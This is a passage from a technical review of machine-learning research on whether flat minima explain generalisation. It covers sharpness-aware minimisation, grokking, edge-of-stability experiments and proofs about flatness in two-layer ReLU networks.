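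Some of the flatness probably reflects confident predictions, since the loss was cross-entropy and nothing limits the size of the outputs without weight decay. Harwani also reports λmax divided by the squared size of the weights, but this does not correct the problem because it makes networks with large weights look even flatter. Adaptive sharpness instead multiplies curvature by the size of the weights.

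Adding SAM to weight decay sped up the change from memorising to generalising. One-layer networks with p = 97 made the change after about 11,200 epochs with weight decay alone and 2,800 with SAM added at ρ = 1, a fourfold speed-up. The largest speed-up for two-layer networks was twofold. Harwani measures these speed-ups in epochs, but each SAM step needs two gradients, so a twofold speed-up saves no computation.

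Harwani attributes the speed-up to flatness because the speed-up grew with ρ up to a point. The final curvatures support this for the two-layer networks, where weight decay alone ended at extremely sharp points and SAM lowered λmax by several orders of magnitude. They do not support it for the one-layer networks. In the one-layer case with p = 113, λmax rose from 0.055 with weight decay alone to 0.40 at ρ = 0.2 and 1.8 at ρ = 0.3, while the speed-up rose to 2.8 and 2.9. These curvatures were measured at the end of training, so SAM may still have helped by lowering curvature when the network began to generalise.

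SAM also shortened training on image and text datasets, including CIFAR-10 and film reviews. Networks trained on these datasets generalise under ordinary training, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of flatness from other causes of generalisation.

### Memorising and generalising with the same trace

Harwani explains these results with a two-layer ReLU network with squared-error loss, which one can analyse by hand. Each input is a list of d numbers, each −1 or 1, and its label is the product of the first two.

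The memorising solution has one hidden unit for each training example xᵢ. The unit's input weights are r·xᵢ, its bias is −r(d − 1), and its output weight is yᵢ/r, where yᵢ is the label and r is a positive number that sets the scale. On xᵢ the unit receives rd − r(d − 1) = r, so it contributes (yᵢ/r)·r = yᵢ to the output. Any other input differs from xᵢ in at least one position, so the sum is at most −r and the unit outputs zero. The network is therefore correct on every training example and outputs zero on every other input.

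The generalising solution has one unit for each possible pattern of the first C numbers in the input, where C is at least 2. Each unit responds to every input that starts with its pattern and outputs the product of the first two numbers. The network needs 2^C units regardless of the number of training examples, and it is correct on all inputs.

In both networks, exactly one unit is active on each training example. When a network fits all its examples under this loss, the trace of the Hessian is the average squared length of the output's gradient. The active unit contributes r² through its output weight, d/r² through its input weights and 1/r² through its bias, so the trace is

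r² + (d + 1)/r²

for both solutions. Their weights differ greatly in size. With d = 10, r = 1, C = 2 and 100 training examples, both traces are 12. The squared weights add up to 92 for each of the 100 memorising units, or 9,200 in total. For the four generalising units they add up to 4 each, or 16 in total. Weight decay therefore favours the generalising solution, while a penalty on the trace is indifferent.

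The generalising solution is about nine times sharper than the memorising one by λmax, which Harwani's theorem does not cover. In the memorising network no two examples share a unit, so the trace of 12 is spread evenly over 100 eigenvalues of 0.12. In the generalising network about 25 examples share each unit and their gradients partly reinforce one another, which gives a λmax of about 1.1. This difference is in line with the experiments on modular addition.

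Harwani explains the speed-up using a version of SAM in which a curvature λ acts like λ(1 + γλ), where γ is proportional to ρ. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, gradient descent is stable up to a curvature of 20 and SAM only up to 12.4. Gradient descent can therefore stay at a memorising solution whose curvature is between these values, while SAM cannot. Harwani argues that weight decay shrinks the memorising network until its curvature enters this range, and that SAM then leaves the memorising solution sooner than gradient descent does.

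In the example above, weight decay would not take the network to a curvature of 12.4. The squared weights of the memorising solution are smallest at r = 0.32, where the curvature is about 1. Reaching 12.4 requires r = 0.09, where the squared weights total 11,300, more than at r = 1. The theorem also does not show where an escaping network ends up. At the same r, the generalising solution has a larger λmax than the memorising one, so it loses stability first.

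### The claim that flatness is necessary

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (NeurIPS 2025), Han, Adilova and colleagues call relative flatness "potentially necessary" for generalisation, which seems to contradict Harwani's conclusion. They first trained a two-layer Transformer on modular arithmetic with weight decay. Relative flatness stayed high while the network memorised and dropped sharply at about the time it began to generalise. Neural collapse, the tight clustering of a network's internal features by class, began earlier, during memorisation.

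Because a shared cause could explain that timing, they also trained networks with a term that rewards sharpness:

loss = cross-entropy − λ · (relative flatness of the final layer)

where λ is here the strength of the term. The networks still fitted nearly all their training data, but their validation accuracy fell:

| Network and data | Ordinary training (%) | With sharpness rewarded (%) |
|---|---|---|
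| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 78 | 60 |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet-100 | 43 | 38 |
| TinyBERT, film-review sentences (SST-5) | 44 | 38 |
| DistilGPT2, film-review sentences (SST-5) | 45 | 37 |

When the team removed the extra term partway through training, they also raised the learning rate and added weight decay. Accuracy then climbed back to the ordinary level, which looks like grokking on a standard dataset, but the recovery cannot be attributed to the removal alone.

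The formula for the measure suggests another explanation for the drop in accuracy. For cross-entropy, the version that they computed is

‖W‖² · ‖φ‖² · (1 − Σp²)

averaged over the training examples, where W is the final layer's weight matrix, φ the features it receives and p the probabilities of the classes. The last factor is largest when the network is least sure of its answer. To keep training stable, the team fixed the length of φ at 1 and capped the size of W, at 50 for CIFAR-10 and 150 for ImageNet-100. With ten and a hundred classes, the measure can then be at most 2,250 and 22,275. The penalised networks had values of 2,210 and 22,213. The extra term had therefore driven the weights to their cap and made the networks about as unsure as they could be. Either change could harm the features that a network learns, whether or not curvature matters in itself.

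Results from milder settings further weaken the claim that flatness is necessary for generalisation. With the penalty ten times weaker on CIFAR-10, the relative flatness measure stayed high, a sign of sharpness, but accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With the weight cap at 20 instead of 50, the network was again much sharper than normal and reached about 75% accuracy.

Han and colleagues also measure the relative flatness of a single layer, while Harwani mainly measures λmax for the whole network. Harwani correctly objects that relative flatness can change with a network's confidence even when its decisions stay the same, but so can λmax.

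Harwani's networks contradict the claim that flatness is necessary even when it is measured as relative flatness, so the choice of measure does not explain the disagreement. In the one-layer runs with p = 113, networks that generalised perfectly with SAM and weight decay had a relative flatness of 1,560, against 48 for networks that had only memorised (higher values mean sharper minima). The failure of SAM alone contradicts the separate claim that flatness is sufficient, which Han and colleagues do not make. Their theory also requires the training examples to represent the full data well in the network's features, and they acknowledge that encouraging flatter minima does not substantially improve generalisation.

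## Changing the learning rate, batch size and regularisation one at a time

Harwani changed flatness on purpose, as did Han and colleagues. Ordinary settings such as the learning rate, batch size and dropout also change curvature, and researchers can vary them one at a time to see whether test accuracy changes with λmax. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton did this in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*.

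### What happened to λmax and accuracy

Most of their runs used VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation. They trained with batches of 100 or 5,000 images, stopped each run at 99% training accuracy, and used the same initial weights in every setting. For dropout, they used a fully connected network with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST.

| Change | λmax | Test accuracy |
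|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | fell | rose |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | fell, staying close to 2/η | levelled off |
| Batch size and learning rate raised together | fell | about the same |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 100 | fell | rose |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 5,000 | fell | flat or slightly lower |
| Dropout up to 0.2 | fell | rose slightly |
| Much higher dropout, such as 0.7 | fell further | fell |
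| Batch normalisation added, low learning rate | about the same | fell |
| Batch normalisation added, high learning rate | about the same | rose |

At a batch size of 100, raising the learning rate lowered λmax and improved accuracy, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. At 5,000, raising the rate still lowered λmax, but beyond a certain point accuracy stopped improving. As the batch size increased through 100, 200, 500, 5,000 and 50,000, the accuracy gain from a large learning rate gradually shrank, while the fall in λmax remained.

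Small-batch networks have a lower λmax than large-batch networks at the same learning rate. Even if curvature only starts to matter once it is low enough, that would not fully explain why small-batch networks are more accurate. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton plotted accuracy against λmax for all the runs, and some small-batch networks were much more accurate than large-batch networks with nearly the same λmax.

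Batch sizes of 100, 200 and 500 with learning rates of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025 respectively all have the same ratio of learning rate to batch size. Networks trained with these settings reached similar accuracy, as the linear scaling rule predicts, but λmax was lowest at the largest learning rate. Accuracy therefore followed the ratio, while λmax followed the learning rate itself. A 32-layer ResNet without normalisation showed the same pattern.

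Batch normalisation altered accuracy but hardly altered λmax, the opposite of the other changes. It also removed the plateau. With normalisation, both a higher learning rate and SAM improved accuracy at a batch size of 5,000, although the SAM result comes from a single run per setting.

These experiments are good evidence that lowering λmax is not enough to improve accuracy, but they don't show what does improve it. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton limit their conclusion to λmax, which they computed on part of the training set, and leave open whether the trace of the Hessian would behave differently.

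### Why others found gains with full batches

The plateau seems to conflict with the results of Wang and Roberts, whose full-batch networks became more accurate once the learning rate passed the stability threshold. The set-ups differ in at least four ways that could matter:

- **Range of learning rates.** λmax in the large-batch VGG-11 runs was close to 2/η, so nearly all of them had reached the edge of stability. A gain that begins at the threshold could lie mostly below the range tested. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Roberts's ResNet20 kept improving far above its lowest rate, which was probably unstable already.
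- **Normalisation.** A standard ResNet20 includes batch normalisation, and Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found large-batch gains with it too.
- **Size.** A standard VGG-11 has millions of weights, and its training set here had 50,000 images, both far more than for Wang and Roberts's small VGG networks.
- **Stopping point.** Wang and Roberts trained to 99.99% accuracy instead of 99%, which gives the runs more time to diverge from one another.

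Normalisation has the most direct support, because Kaur, Cohen and Lipton changed it while keeping the rest of the set-up the same.

### Step sizes that flatten too early

Both groups chose the learning rate in advance. Galli and colleagues let it adapt, to find the largest step size with which gradient descent still converges. At each step, their method tries a step size and checks whether the resulting loss is below an average of past losses. It doubles the step size if the check succeeds and halves it if not, ending within a factor of two of the largest step size that passes. Because the average can be higher than the current loss, the method accepts some steps that increase the loss.

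One study trained six architectures with full batches on 5,000-image subsets of four image datasets, mainly with squared-error loss. The product of learning rate and sharpness was usually above 2 from the start, so training began at the edge of stability instead of reaching it later. In many runs, sharpness dropped to exactly 2/K, where K is the number of classes.

This value is the lowest possible. The last layer of a network adds a trainable bias to each of its K outputs. The loss averages the squared errors of the K outputs, so its second derivative with respect to each bias is 2/K, whatever the other weights are. These second derivatives are diagonal entries of the Hessian, and the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as every entry on its diagonal, so λmax cannot fall below 0.2 with ten classes.

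Runs that reached this floor within about 100 steps stopped learning. With ten classes, their loss stayed near 0.09, the value for a network that outputs 0.1 for every class. In at least one layer of these networks, over 95% of the units output values close to zero. The hidden layers received almost no gradient, and only the biases of the last layer kept changing. The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, so these points were saddles rather than minima, and the loss could still fall in some directions.

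The remedy is to keep the step size η below K, the number of classes. The stability threshold is 2/η, so a step size of K forces sharpness down to its floor of 2/K, while a smaller step size leaves some room above it. With ten classes and η = 8, for example, the threshold is 0.25 and the floor is 0.2. When Galli and colleagues kept the step size below K, runs that had stalled reached a low training loss, often with better test accuracy than a rival method that sets its step size from measured curvature.

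The stalled runs don't contradict the flat-minima hypothesis, which compares solutions that fit the training data, but they show that a network can become as flat as possible without learning anything. The training sets were small, and Galli and colleagues say that larger experiments are needed to confirm the accuracy results.

### A narrow band of starting rates

Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, asked how large the initial learning rate should be when training ends with a small one. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with mini-batches. In a network with normalisation, scaling up the weights leaves the outputs unchanged but makes each step smaller relative to the weights, so the effect of a fixed learning rate depends on the size of the weights. To avoid this, they kept the length of the weight vector constant.

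They first trained at a fixed learning rate until the loss settled. At low rates the network fitted the training data, at medium rates the loss hovered at some level above zero, and at high rates the network did no better than guessing. Full-batch training at the edge of stability can still fit the data, so the boundary between low and medium rates is not the stability threshold 2/η.

They then continued each run at a small rate, or averaged the weights of several later snapshots. The best initial rates were in a band just above the boundary, in the lower part of the medium range. Networks started there were more accurate than any trained at a constant low rate, and the final rate hardly mattered. Starting higher in the medium range gave less accurate networks, and their accuracy depended on the final rate. Lowering the rate gradually through the best band recovered much of the lost accuracy.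 In an ordinary set-up with momentum, weight decay and image augmentation, starting in the band gave about 95% test accuracy, as good as a standard schedule.

Wang and Roberts's ResNet20 improved with every doubling of the learning rate until training diverged, so it had no such optimum. But all of its runs fitted the training data almost perfectly, so they resemble the low-rate runs of Sadrtdinov and colleagues, where the largest constant rate was also the best.

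Sadrtdinov and colleagues offer two explanations for the band, one of which is geometric. Error was mostly low along the straight line between solutions that started from the same point in the band, which suggests that training had found a single basin of good solutions. Solutions from higher initial rates were further apart, with higher training error between them.

The other explanation is that the learning rate affects what the network learns. Accuracy on test images filtered to keep only coarse, medium or fine detail showed that networks from the band relied mainly on medium detail, while low-rate networks used coarse and medium detail about equally. In an artificial task with 16 equally informative features, low-rate networks partly learned all of them but none reliably, while networks from the band mainly learned a few.

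Sharpness explains less of the difference in accuracy. Among low learning rates, higher ones gave flatter and more accurate networks, but the relation was less simple for networks that started at medium rates. The learning rate could therefore improve accuracy by changing which features the network uses, whether or not those features make the minimum flatter.

### Small weights against low sharpness

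A larger learning rate can also make the weights larger. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) trained networks with full batches from the same starting weights at many learning rates, and stopped each run at the same training loss. Most runs used fully connected networks and 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. They also ran checks on convolutional networks, a ResNet and a vision Transformer.

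Sharpness stayed about constant up to a critical learning rate η and fell in proportion to 1/η above it, as the edge of stability predicts. The total weight size (the sum of the absolute values of the weights) was also about constant up to the critical rate, but grew roughly linearly with η above it.

In every comparison, a learning rate above the critical one gave the best test loss, in line with Wang and Roberts's results. On MNIST with squared-error loss, test loss rose again at still higher rates, so the curve was U-shaped. On CIFAR-10, the U shape was weaker with cross-entropy and absent with squared error.

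Matveev and colleagues analyse the conflict in a network that multiplies each input xᵢ by wᵢ² and adds up the results. The network trains on one example, which many different choices of weights fit perfectly. Suppose the example has inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 3, and the true rule is to add the two inputs. Any weights with w₁² + 2w₂² = 3 fit the example, and their sharpness is 4(w₁² + 4w₂²). The last column gives the average squared error on new inputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

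| w₁² | w₂² | Sum of squared weights | Sharpness | Highest stable η | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24 | 0.083 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 0.167 | 5 |

From small equal starting weights, gradient flow ends close to the minimum in the first row, which has the smallest weights. A learning rate above 0.083 makes that minimum unstable, so training has to settle at a flatter one with larger weights. If it settles at the sharpest minimum that is still stable, the error falls to zero as the learning rate increases to η = 0.1, then rises. The best learning rate here is a compromise between small weights and flatness.

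The best setting depends on the rule to be learned. If the true target had been the first input alone, the flattest minimum would have been exactly right. Matveev and colleagues prove that neither extreme minimises the expected error in their regression model, where small weights do better than low sharpness. But in a similar classification model, low sharpness does better.

### Sharper networks that generalise better

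Regularisation can raise sharpness and accuracy at the same time. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, image augmentation or SAM, alone or in pairs. They ran each setting ten times, with the same ten sets of initial weights and the same order of training images.

The table gives two measures of sharpness, relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, and higher values of both mean sharper networks. Calibration error is the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

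| Training | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 100 | 72.0 | 18.6 | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 72.1 | 17.4 | 60 | 0.07 |
| SAM | 100 | 79.4 | 10.8 | 75 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100 | 80.2 | 9.6 | 89 | 0.13 |
| Augmentation | 99 | 88.6 | 7.7 | 2,903 | 3.9 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 98 | 90.8 | 1.4 | 4,971 | 5.6 |

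The flattest network was the least accurate, and the sharpest was the most accurate. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and is not by itself a sign of poor generalisation. They support this with a toy task of separating two concentric circles of points. The networks became sharper as the circles moved closer together, but all of them classified every test point correctly.

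Differences in confidence probably explain much of the pattern on CIFAR-10. With cross-entropy, both measures shrink as a network's predictions become more confident, and the unregularised network had a training loss of about 0.0001. The augmented networks had not fitted every training image and were much less overconfident, so their higher sharpness may be weak evidence about the shape of the valley they were in. For the same reason, the result does not contradict the finding that SAM lowers λmax.

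The rule also has exceptions. Weight decay alone made the network sharper without making it more accurate. SAM with a very small radius (0.0025) made it flatter and slightly more accurate, at 73.3%. At the best radius, 0.25, accuracy reached 83.5% with a relative flatness of 4,876. At 0.5, accuracy dropped to 62.9% because the network no longer fitted its training data.

The learning rate and batch size also affected sharpness. Networks trained with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01 were flatter than those trained in the other settings, but within each setting regularisation still tended to raise sharpness. Pooling networks from different settings can therefore show the opposite of the trend within each setting.

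### Which training examples gain at the edge of stability

The learning rate also affects which training examples a network learns first. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected network to tell cars from trucks, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, full batches and η = 0.01. When sharpness first reached 2/η = 200, they split the run in two. One branch kept the same rate and stayed at the edge of stability, while the other used half the rate, which raised 2/η to 400 and let sharpness climb again. They compared the branches at equal values of step count times learning rate to account for the difference in step size.

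They tracked four groups of 50 training images:

- typical images, close to the average of their class
- boundary images, whose nearest neighbours belong to both classes
- displaced images, made by moving typical ones far away from the other class
- mislabelled images, which are typical ones with the wrong label

The branch at the edge of stability reduced the loss faster on displaced and mislabelled images, while the branch with the lower rate did better on typical and boundary images. Similar trade-offs appeared with other architectures, optimisers and pairs of classes, but they weakened as the number of classes grew.

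The self-stabilisation theory of Damian and colleagues explains why some groups gain. The push towards lower sharpness S changes the loss ℓ of a group by about

−η(α/β) ∇ℓ·∇S

per step, where α is the strength of progressive sharpening and β that of the restoring push, as before. A group gains from the push if its loss falls when sharpness falls. For the training loss as a whole, ∇L·∇S equals −α, so the push slows learning on average whenever progressive sharpening is under way. Some examples can then gain only if others lose more.

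As a simpler stand-in for ∇ℓ·∇S, Kwag and colleagues measured the alignment between a group's gradient and the top Hessian eigenvector. When training reached the edge, this alignment was close to its maximum of 1 for displaced images and below 0.2 for boundary images. To test whether alignment mattered, they moved the displaced images the same distance but in random directions. The alignment fell sharply, and most of the advantage disappeared.

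The size of the gradient also mattered. With cross-entropy, the gradients of the displaced images shrank once the network classified them confidently, but the mislabelled images kept large gradients and became the only group to gain from staying at the edge. Learning wrong labels faster could raise test error, so a large learning rate might help less on data with many labelling mistakes.

Kwag and colleagues also looked for effects at test time, using images of cats and dogs, which are harder to separate. Here the boundary images dominated the top eigenvector, and the branch at the edge of stability was better at classifying boundary test images that had been slightly altered to fool the network. When the team moved the displaced images much further out, those images dominated the eigenvector instead. The lower-rate branch then did better on the altered boundary images, and the branch at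 the edge did better on very distant images. Each comparison comes from a single run, and the test on altered images used only 50 images.

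## Two-layer networks where flatness and generalisation can be compared by proof

Experiments can only compare the networks that training reaches. For a network with one hidden layer, theorists can describe every minimum of the training loss, so they can prove or disprove that flat minima generalise well for a given kind of network and data. A single flat minimum with a high test error is enough to disprove it. Researchers have proved the claim in some cases and found counterexamples in others.

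### How the learning rate limits bends

A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer computes a chain of straight segments. The chain bends at points called knots, where a hidden unit switches on or off. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, considered networks that fit every training example exactly under squared-error loss. They proved that if training at learning rate η can stay at such a minimum, then

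sum over knots of |change in slope| · g(knot) ≤ 1/η − 1/2

The weight g depends only on the training inputs. Let X be a training input picked at random. For the inputs to the right of a point x, compute

P(X > x)² · E[X − x | X > x] · √(1 + E[X | X > x]²)

and do the same for the inputs to the left. The smaller of the two numbers is g(x). It is largest near the middle of the data, falls towards the edges and is zero outside them. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a function with a single knot can bend by at most these amounts:

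| Position of the knot | g | Largest change in slope, η = 0.4 | Largest change in slope, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 14 | 712 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 102 | 5,100 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 11,600 | 577,000 |

A larger learning rate therefore forces a smoother function in the middle of the data, but has little effect near the edges.

The proof combines two inequalities. A minimum is stable only if λmax is at most 2/η. The team also showed that λmax is at least 1 plus twice the weighted sum of slope changes, for all weights that compute the function. Rescaling a network, as Dinh and colleagues did, can increase λmax but cannot reduce it below this bound. The bound therefore links curvature to the function itself.

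In one experiment, the team trained a network until it was close to a minimum and then tripled the learning rate. The loss jumped, and training ended at a smoother function. The theorem covers only exact fits with one input variable, and it constrains the function's smoothness but does not bound test error. It also assumes that no knot falls on a training input, although a second version allows this by adding an extra term.

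### Noisy labels

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, dropped the assumption of an exact fit. With training loss L and inputs no larger than x_max in size (with x_max at least 1), the limit on the weighted sum becomes

1/η − 1/2 + x_max · √(2L)

This matters when the labels contain random errors, because an exact fit reproduces them. Suppose the true function is zero and n evenly spaced inputs have labels of pure noise with standard deviation σ. Neighbouring labels differ by about σ over a distance of about 1/n, so an exact fit must change slope by about σn at nearly every point, or about σn² in total. Qiao and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot settle at such a fit unless η shrinks in proportion to 1/n². Doubling the number of examples therefore cuts the largest usable learning rate for memorising noise to about a quarter.

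They also prove two results about new data. For any network with λmax at most 2/η, the gap between training and test loss shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), where n is the number of training examples, provided that the network's outputs and the labels are bounded. The second result covers networks that fit the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does. Their error against the true function shrinks as n^(−4/5), which is close to the best possible rate. With ten times as many examples, this error falls by a factor of 6.3, whereas methods that keep a network's features fixed can guarantee a factor of only 4.6.

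The theory also predicts that the learning rate can be too large, because a large learning rate limits bending so strictly that it can rule out a true function that bends a lot. In an experiment with 30 noisy points from a tent-shaped function and 100 hidden units, the test error was U-shaped in η. At η = 0.01 the network fit the noise. At η = 0.4 it computed a simple function with few knots, partly because training had pushed most of the knots outside the range of the data.

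This is the clearest case in which a larger learning rate leads to lower curvature, a simpler function and a better guarantee on test error. The result holds only away from the edges of the data, for example in the middle two-thirds if the inputs are spread evenly. The theorems also do not show that gradient descent reaches low training loss.

The loss function matters too. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, study the two-class form of cross-entropy. They prove near-optimal generalisation guarantees for flat solutions in the region between the outermost inputs where the network is still uncertain. But they also construct overfitted networks that are wrongly certain everywhere and have curvature arbitrarily close to zero. These networks have extremely large weights, which make them overconfident, and the same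 problem makes sharpness hard to interpret in experiments with cross-entropy.

### Filling in a table with the flattest fit

*Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) gives another positive result, for a simpler model. The task is to recover an unknown table of numbers M from a limited set of measurements. M has low rank, meaning that its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. The model writes the table as a product LRᵀ of two matrices of weights, which may have many more columns than necessary, so many choices of L and R fit the measurements exactly but give different tables.

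A two-by-two table has three entries known to be 1 and a fourth, c, that is unknown. Each known entry adds twice the sum of the squared lengths of its row of L and its row of R to the trace of the Hessian. The smallest trace a fit can have is 13.9 if c = 0, 12 if c = 1 and 16 if c = 2. The flattest fit has c = 1, which makes the table's two rows identical and its rank 1. In general, low curvature here means small weights, which favour tables of low rank.

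Ding and colleagues prove that if each measurement is a random weighted sum of the entries, the flattest exact fit recovers M with high probability. The number of measurements needed is proportional to the rank times the longer side of the table. They prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. For missing entries, as in the example, they prove only approximate recovery, though their experiments suggest recovery is exact.

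The flatness measure is the Hessian trace, adjusted for tables that are not square. The theorems concern only the flattest fits, but a learning rate just excludes fits that are too sharp, so the theorems do not show that training at a large learning rate would find M.

### One bias term breaks the link

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that small changes to a ReLU network can determine whether flatness implies generalisation. They used a version of XOR in which the label is the product of the first two of d inputs, a task Harwani later used to explain grokking.

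Harwani's memorising and generalising networks have the same Hessian trace, r² + (d + 1)/r². Its minimum is 2√(d + 1), reached when r⁴ = d + 1. Wen and colleagues had already proved that no network with bias terms that fits the data exactly can be flatter than this. Their squared-error loss is twice as large as Harwani's, so their lower bound is 4√(d + 1), or 22.3 for d = 30.

A memorising network and a four-unit network that computes the true rule both reach this limit, so they are equally flat. With 30 inputs and 100 examples, the memorising network is right on 100 of about 1.07 billion possible inputs, while the four-unit network is right on all of them. Raising the learning rate would not exclude the memorising network unless η exceeded about 9, because its λmax is about 0.22.

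Without the bias terms, all the flattest fits generalise. A unit without a bias responds to exactly one of x and −x, unless its weighted sum is zero. When the number of training examples n is much larger than the input dimension d, each unit therefore responds to about half the examples and cannot single out one. Wen and colleagues prove that the test loss of the flattest fits is then at most about d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

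They also analysed two simplified forms of normalisation. Batch normalisation here divides each unit's activation by its root-mean-square value over the training set. Layer normalisation divides all the activations for one example by their combined length. They then trained each kind of network with SAM, using a batch size of 1, on 100 examples with 30 inputs:

| Network | Do all the flattest fits generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
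|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Bias and batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Batch normalisation penalises units that respond to only one example. With 100 examples, the memorising network's trace cannot fall below 40, while the four-unit network's can get arbitrarily close to 8. The proof for batch normalisation assumes an unusually complete training set, but SAM found a good solution without such a set. In that solution, the weights on the two inputs that matter were more than seven times as large as those on any other input.

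In the network with a bias and no normalisation, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but it generalised much worse, and its performance on new data declined after 4,000 epochs. The same happened when softplus, a smooth alternative, replaced the ReLU units.

With layer normalisation, the flattest fits again include networks that only memorise, but SAM found a network that generalised almost perfectly. It still did so when Wen and colleagues capped the size of the first layer's weights, which stopped the network from becoming flatter just by growing them. Something other than low sharpness must have steered SAM to the better solution, but they do not identify it.

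A flattest network that memorises exists for any labels, not only those from the XOR rule, as long as no training input is a weighted average of the others. This also holds for deeper networks with a bias in the first layer. The SAM results come from experiments on a few small tasks. The theorems use the trace of the Hessian and do not show where training ends.

### Many inputs and neural shattering

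A bias term can prevent flat solutions from generalising when a network has 30 inputs, but Qiao and colleagues showed that it does not when there is only one. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) explains how this effect depends on the number of inputs, d.

Their starting point is the same limit on bending, which *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) had already extended to several inputs for exact fits. A hidden unit now switches on along a plane, and its contribution to the weighted sum is the size of its weights times g. If the inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 and the plane is at distance t from the centre, then, up to a constant,

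g = (1 − t)^(d + 2)

At t = 0.5, this equals 1/8 with one input and 1/4,096 with ten. So a unit that responds only to a thin cap at the edge of the ball can have very large weights without making the minimum sharp.

This gets worse in high-dimensional balls, because the number of separate caps that fit around the edge grows exponentially with d, and a network can fit noise in each one independently. Most of the data also lies near the edge when d is large. The outer tenth of the radius contains 10% of the data when d = 1, 65% when d = 10 and over 99% when d = 50. Liang and colleagues call the result neural shattering, because the units split the data into small pieces.

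The largest gap between training and test loss among flat, stable solutions provably shrinks to zero as the number of examples n grows, at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), where d is the number of inputs. Provably, no method of estimating test loss can guarantee a rate better than n^(−2/(d+1)) for all such solutions. Networks whose weights are kept small by weight decay have a guaranteed rate of about n^(−1/4), whatever the number of inputs. Going by these rates alone, halving the gap takes 16 times as much data under weight decay. For flat solutions it takes at least 45 times as much with ten inputs and at least 47 million times as much with fifty.

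With seven or fewer inputs, 2/(d + 1) is at least 1/4, so these rates do not show an advantage for weight decay. Even with one input, though, including the edges of the data weakens the guaranteed rate for the error against the true function from n^(−4/5), which Qiao and colleagues proved for the middle, to n^(−4/11).

To look for shattering in practice, the team trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 examples with ten inputs. The true function was linear, and the label noise had variance 1. At η = 0.9 without weight decay, sharpness hovered around 2/η = 2.2, and each unit responded to at most about 10% of the examples. The network's error was about 1.1, roughly the error one would expect against the true function if the network had copied the noise. With weight decay and η = 0.01, the units responded to most of the data and the error was 0.055. The two runs differed in learning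 rate as well as weight decay, so they do not isolate the effect of either.

A second experiment varied the input dimension from one to five and the number of examples, n, from 32 to 512. In five dimensions, the error of plain gradient descent fell only as about n^(−0.1), while with weight decay it fell faster than n^(−0.5). The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer, squared-error loss and inputs spread evenly over a ball.

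### Where the data lie

Real data are not spread evenly over a ball. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) proves that the shape of the data can strengthen or destroy the guarantee.

If the inputs lie on a few flat m-dimensional pieces of a d-dimensional input space, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)). The exponent depends on m and not on d because a hidden unit can only divide the data by where its plane cuts those pieces. On a line, for example, the plane cuts at a single point, called a knot.

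At the other extreme, if all the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, a plane can cut off each input from all the others. With labels no larger than D in size, there is then a network that fits any labels exactly, with

λmax ≤ 1 + (D² + 2)/n

For 1,000 examples and labels between −1 and 1, the upper bound on λmax is 1.003. A network that has memorised random labels is therefore stable at any learning rate below about 1.99, and no practical limit on λmax can exclude it. This also helps explain the XOR example, whose inputs all have the same length and so lie on a sphere.

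The team trained networks on data from a sphere and from a set of 20 lines, with 50 inputs and noise of variance 1. On the sphere, the network quickly fitted the noise and ended with an error of 1.02 against the true function. On the lines, its error was 0.07. They also compared 30,000 MNIST images with random Gaussian inputs, using labels from the same function. The network fitted the Gaussian data quickly but resisted overfitting on the images for tens of thousands of steps.

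The MNIST result suggests that flatness may help more on natural images than the worst-case theorems imply, because such images lie close to low-dimensional structures. This evidence is indirect because the theorem requires the data to lie exactly on flat pieces. The guaranteed rate is also slow unless m is very small; for m = 10 it is n^(−1/24).

### Flat minima in convex problems

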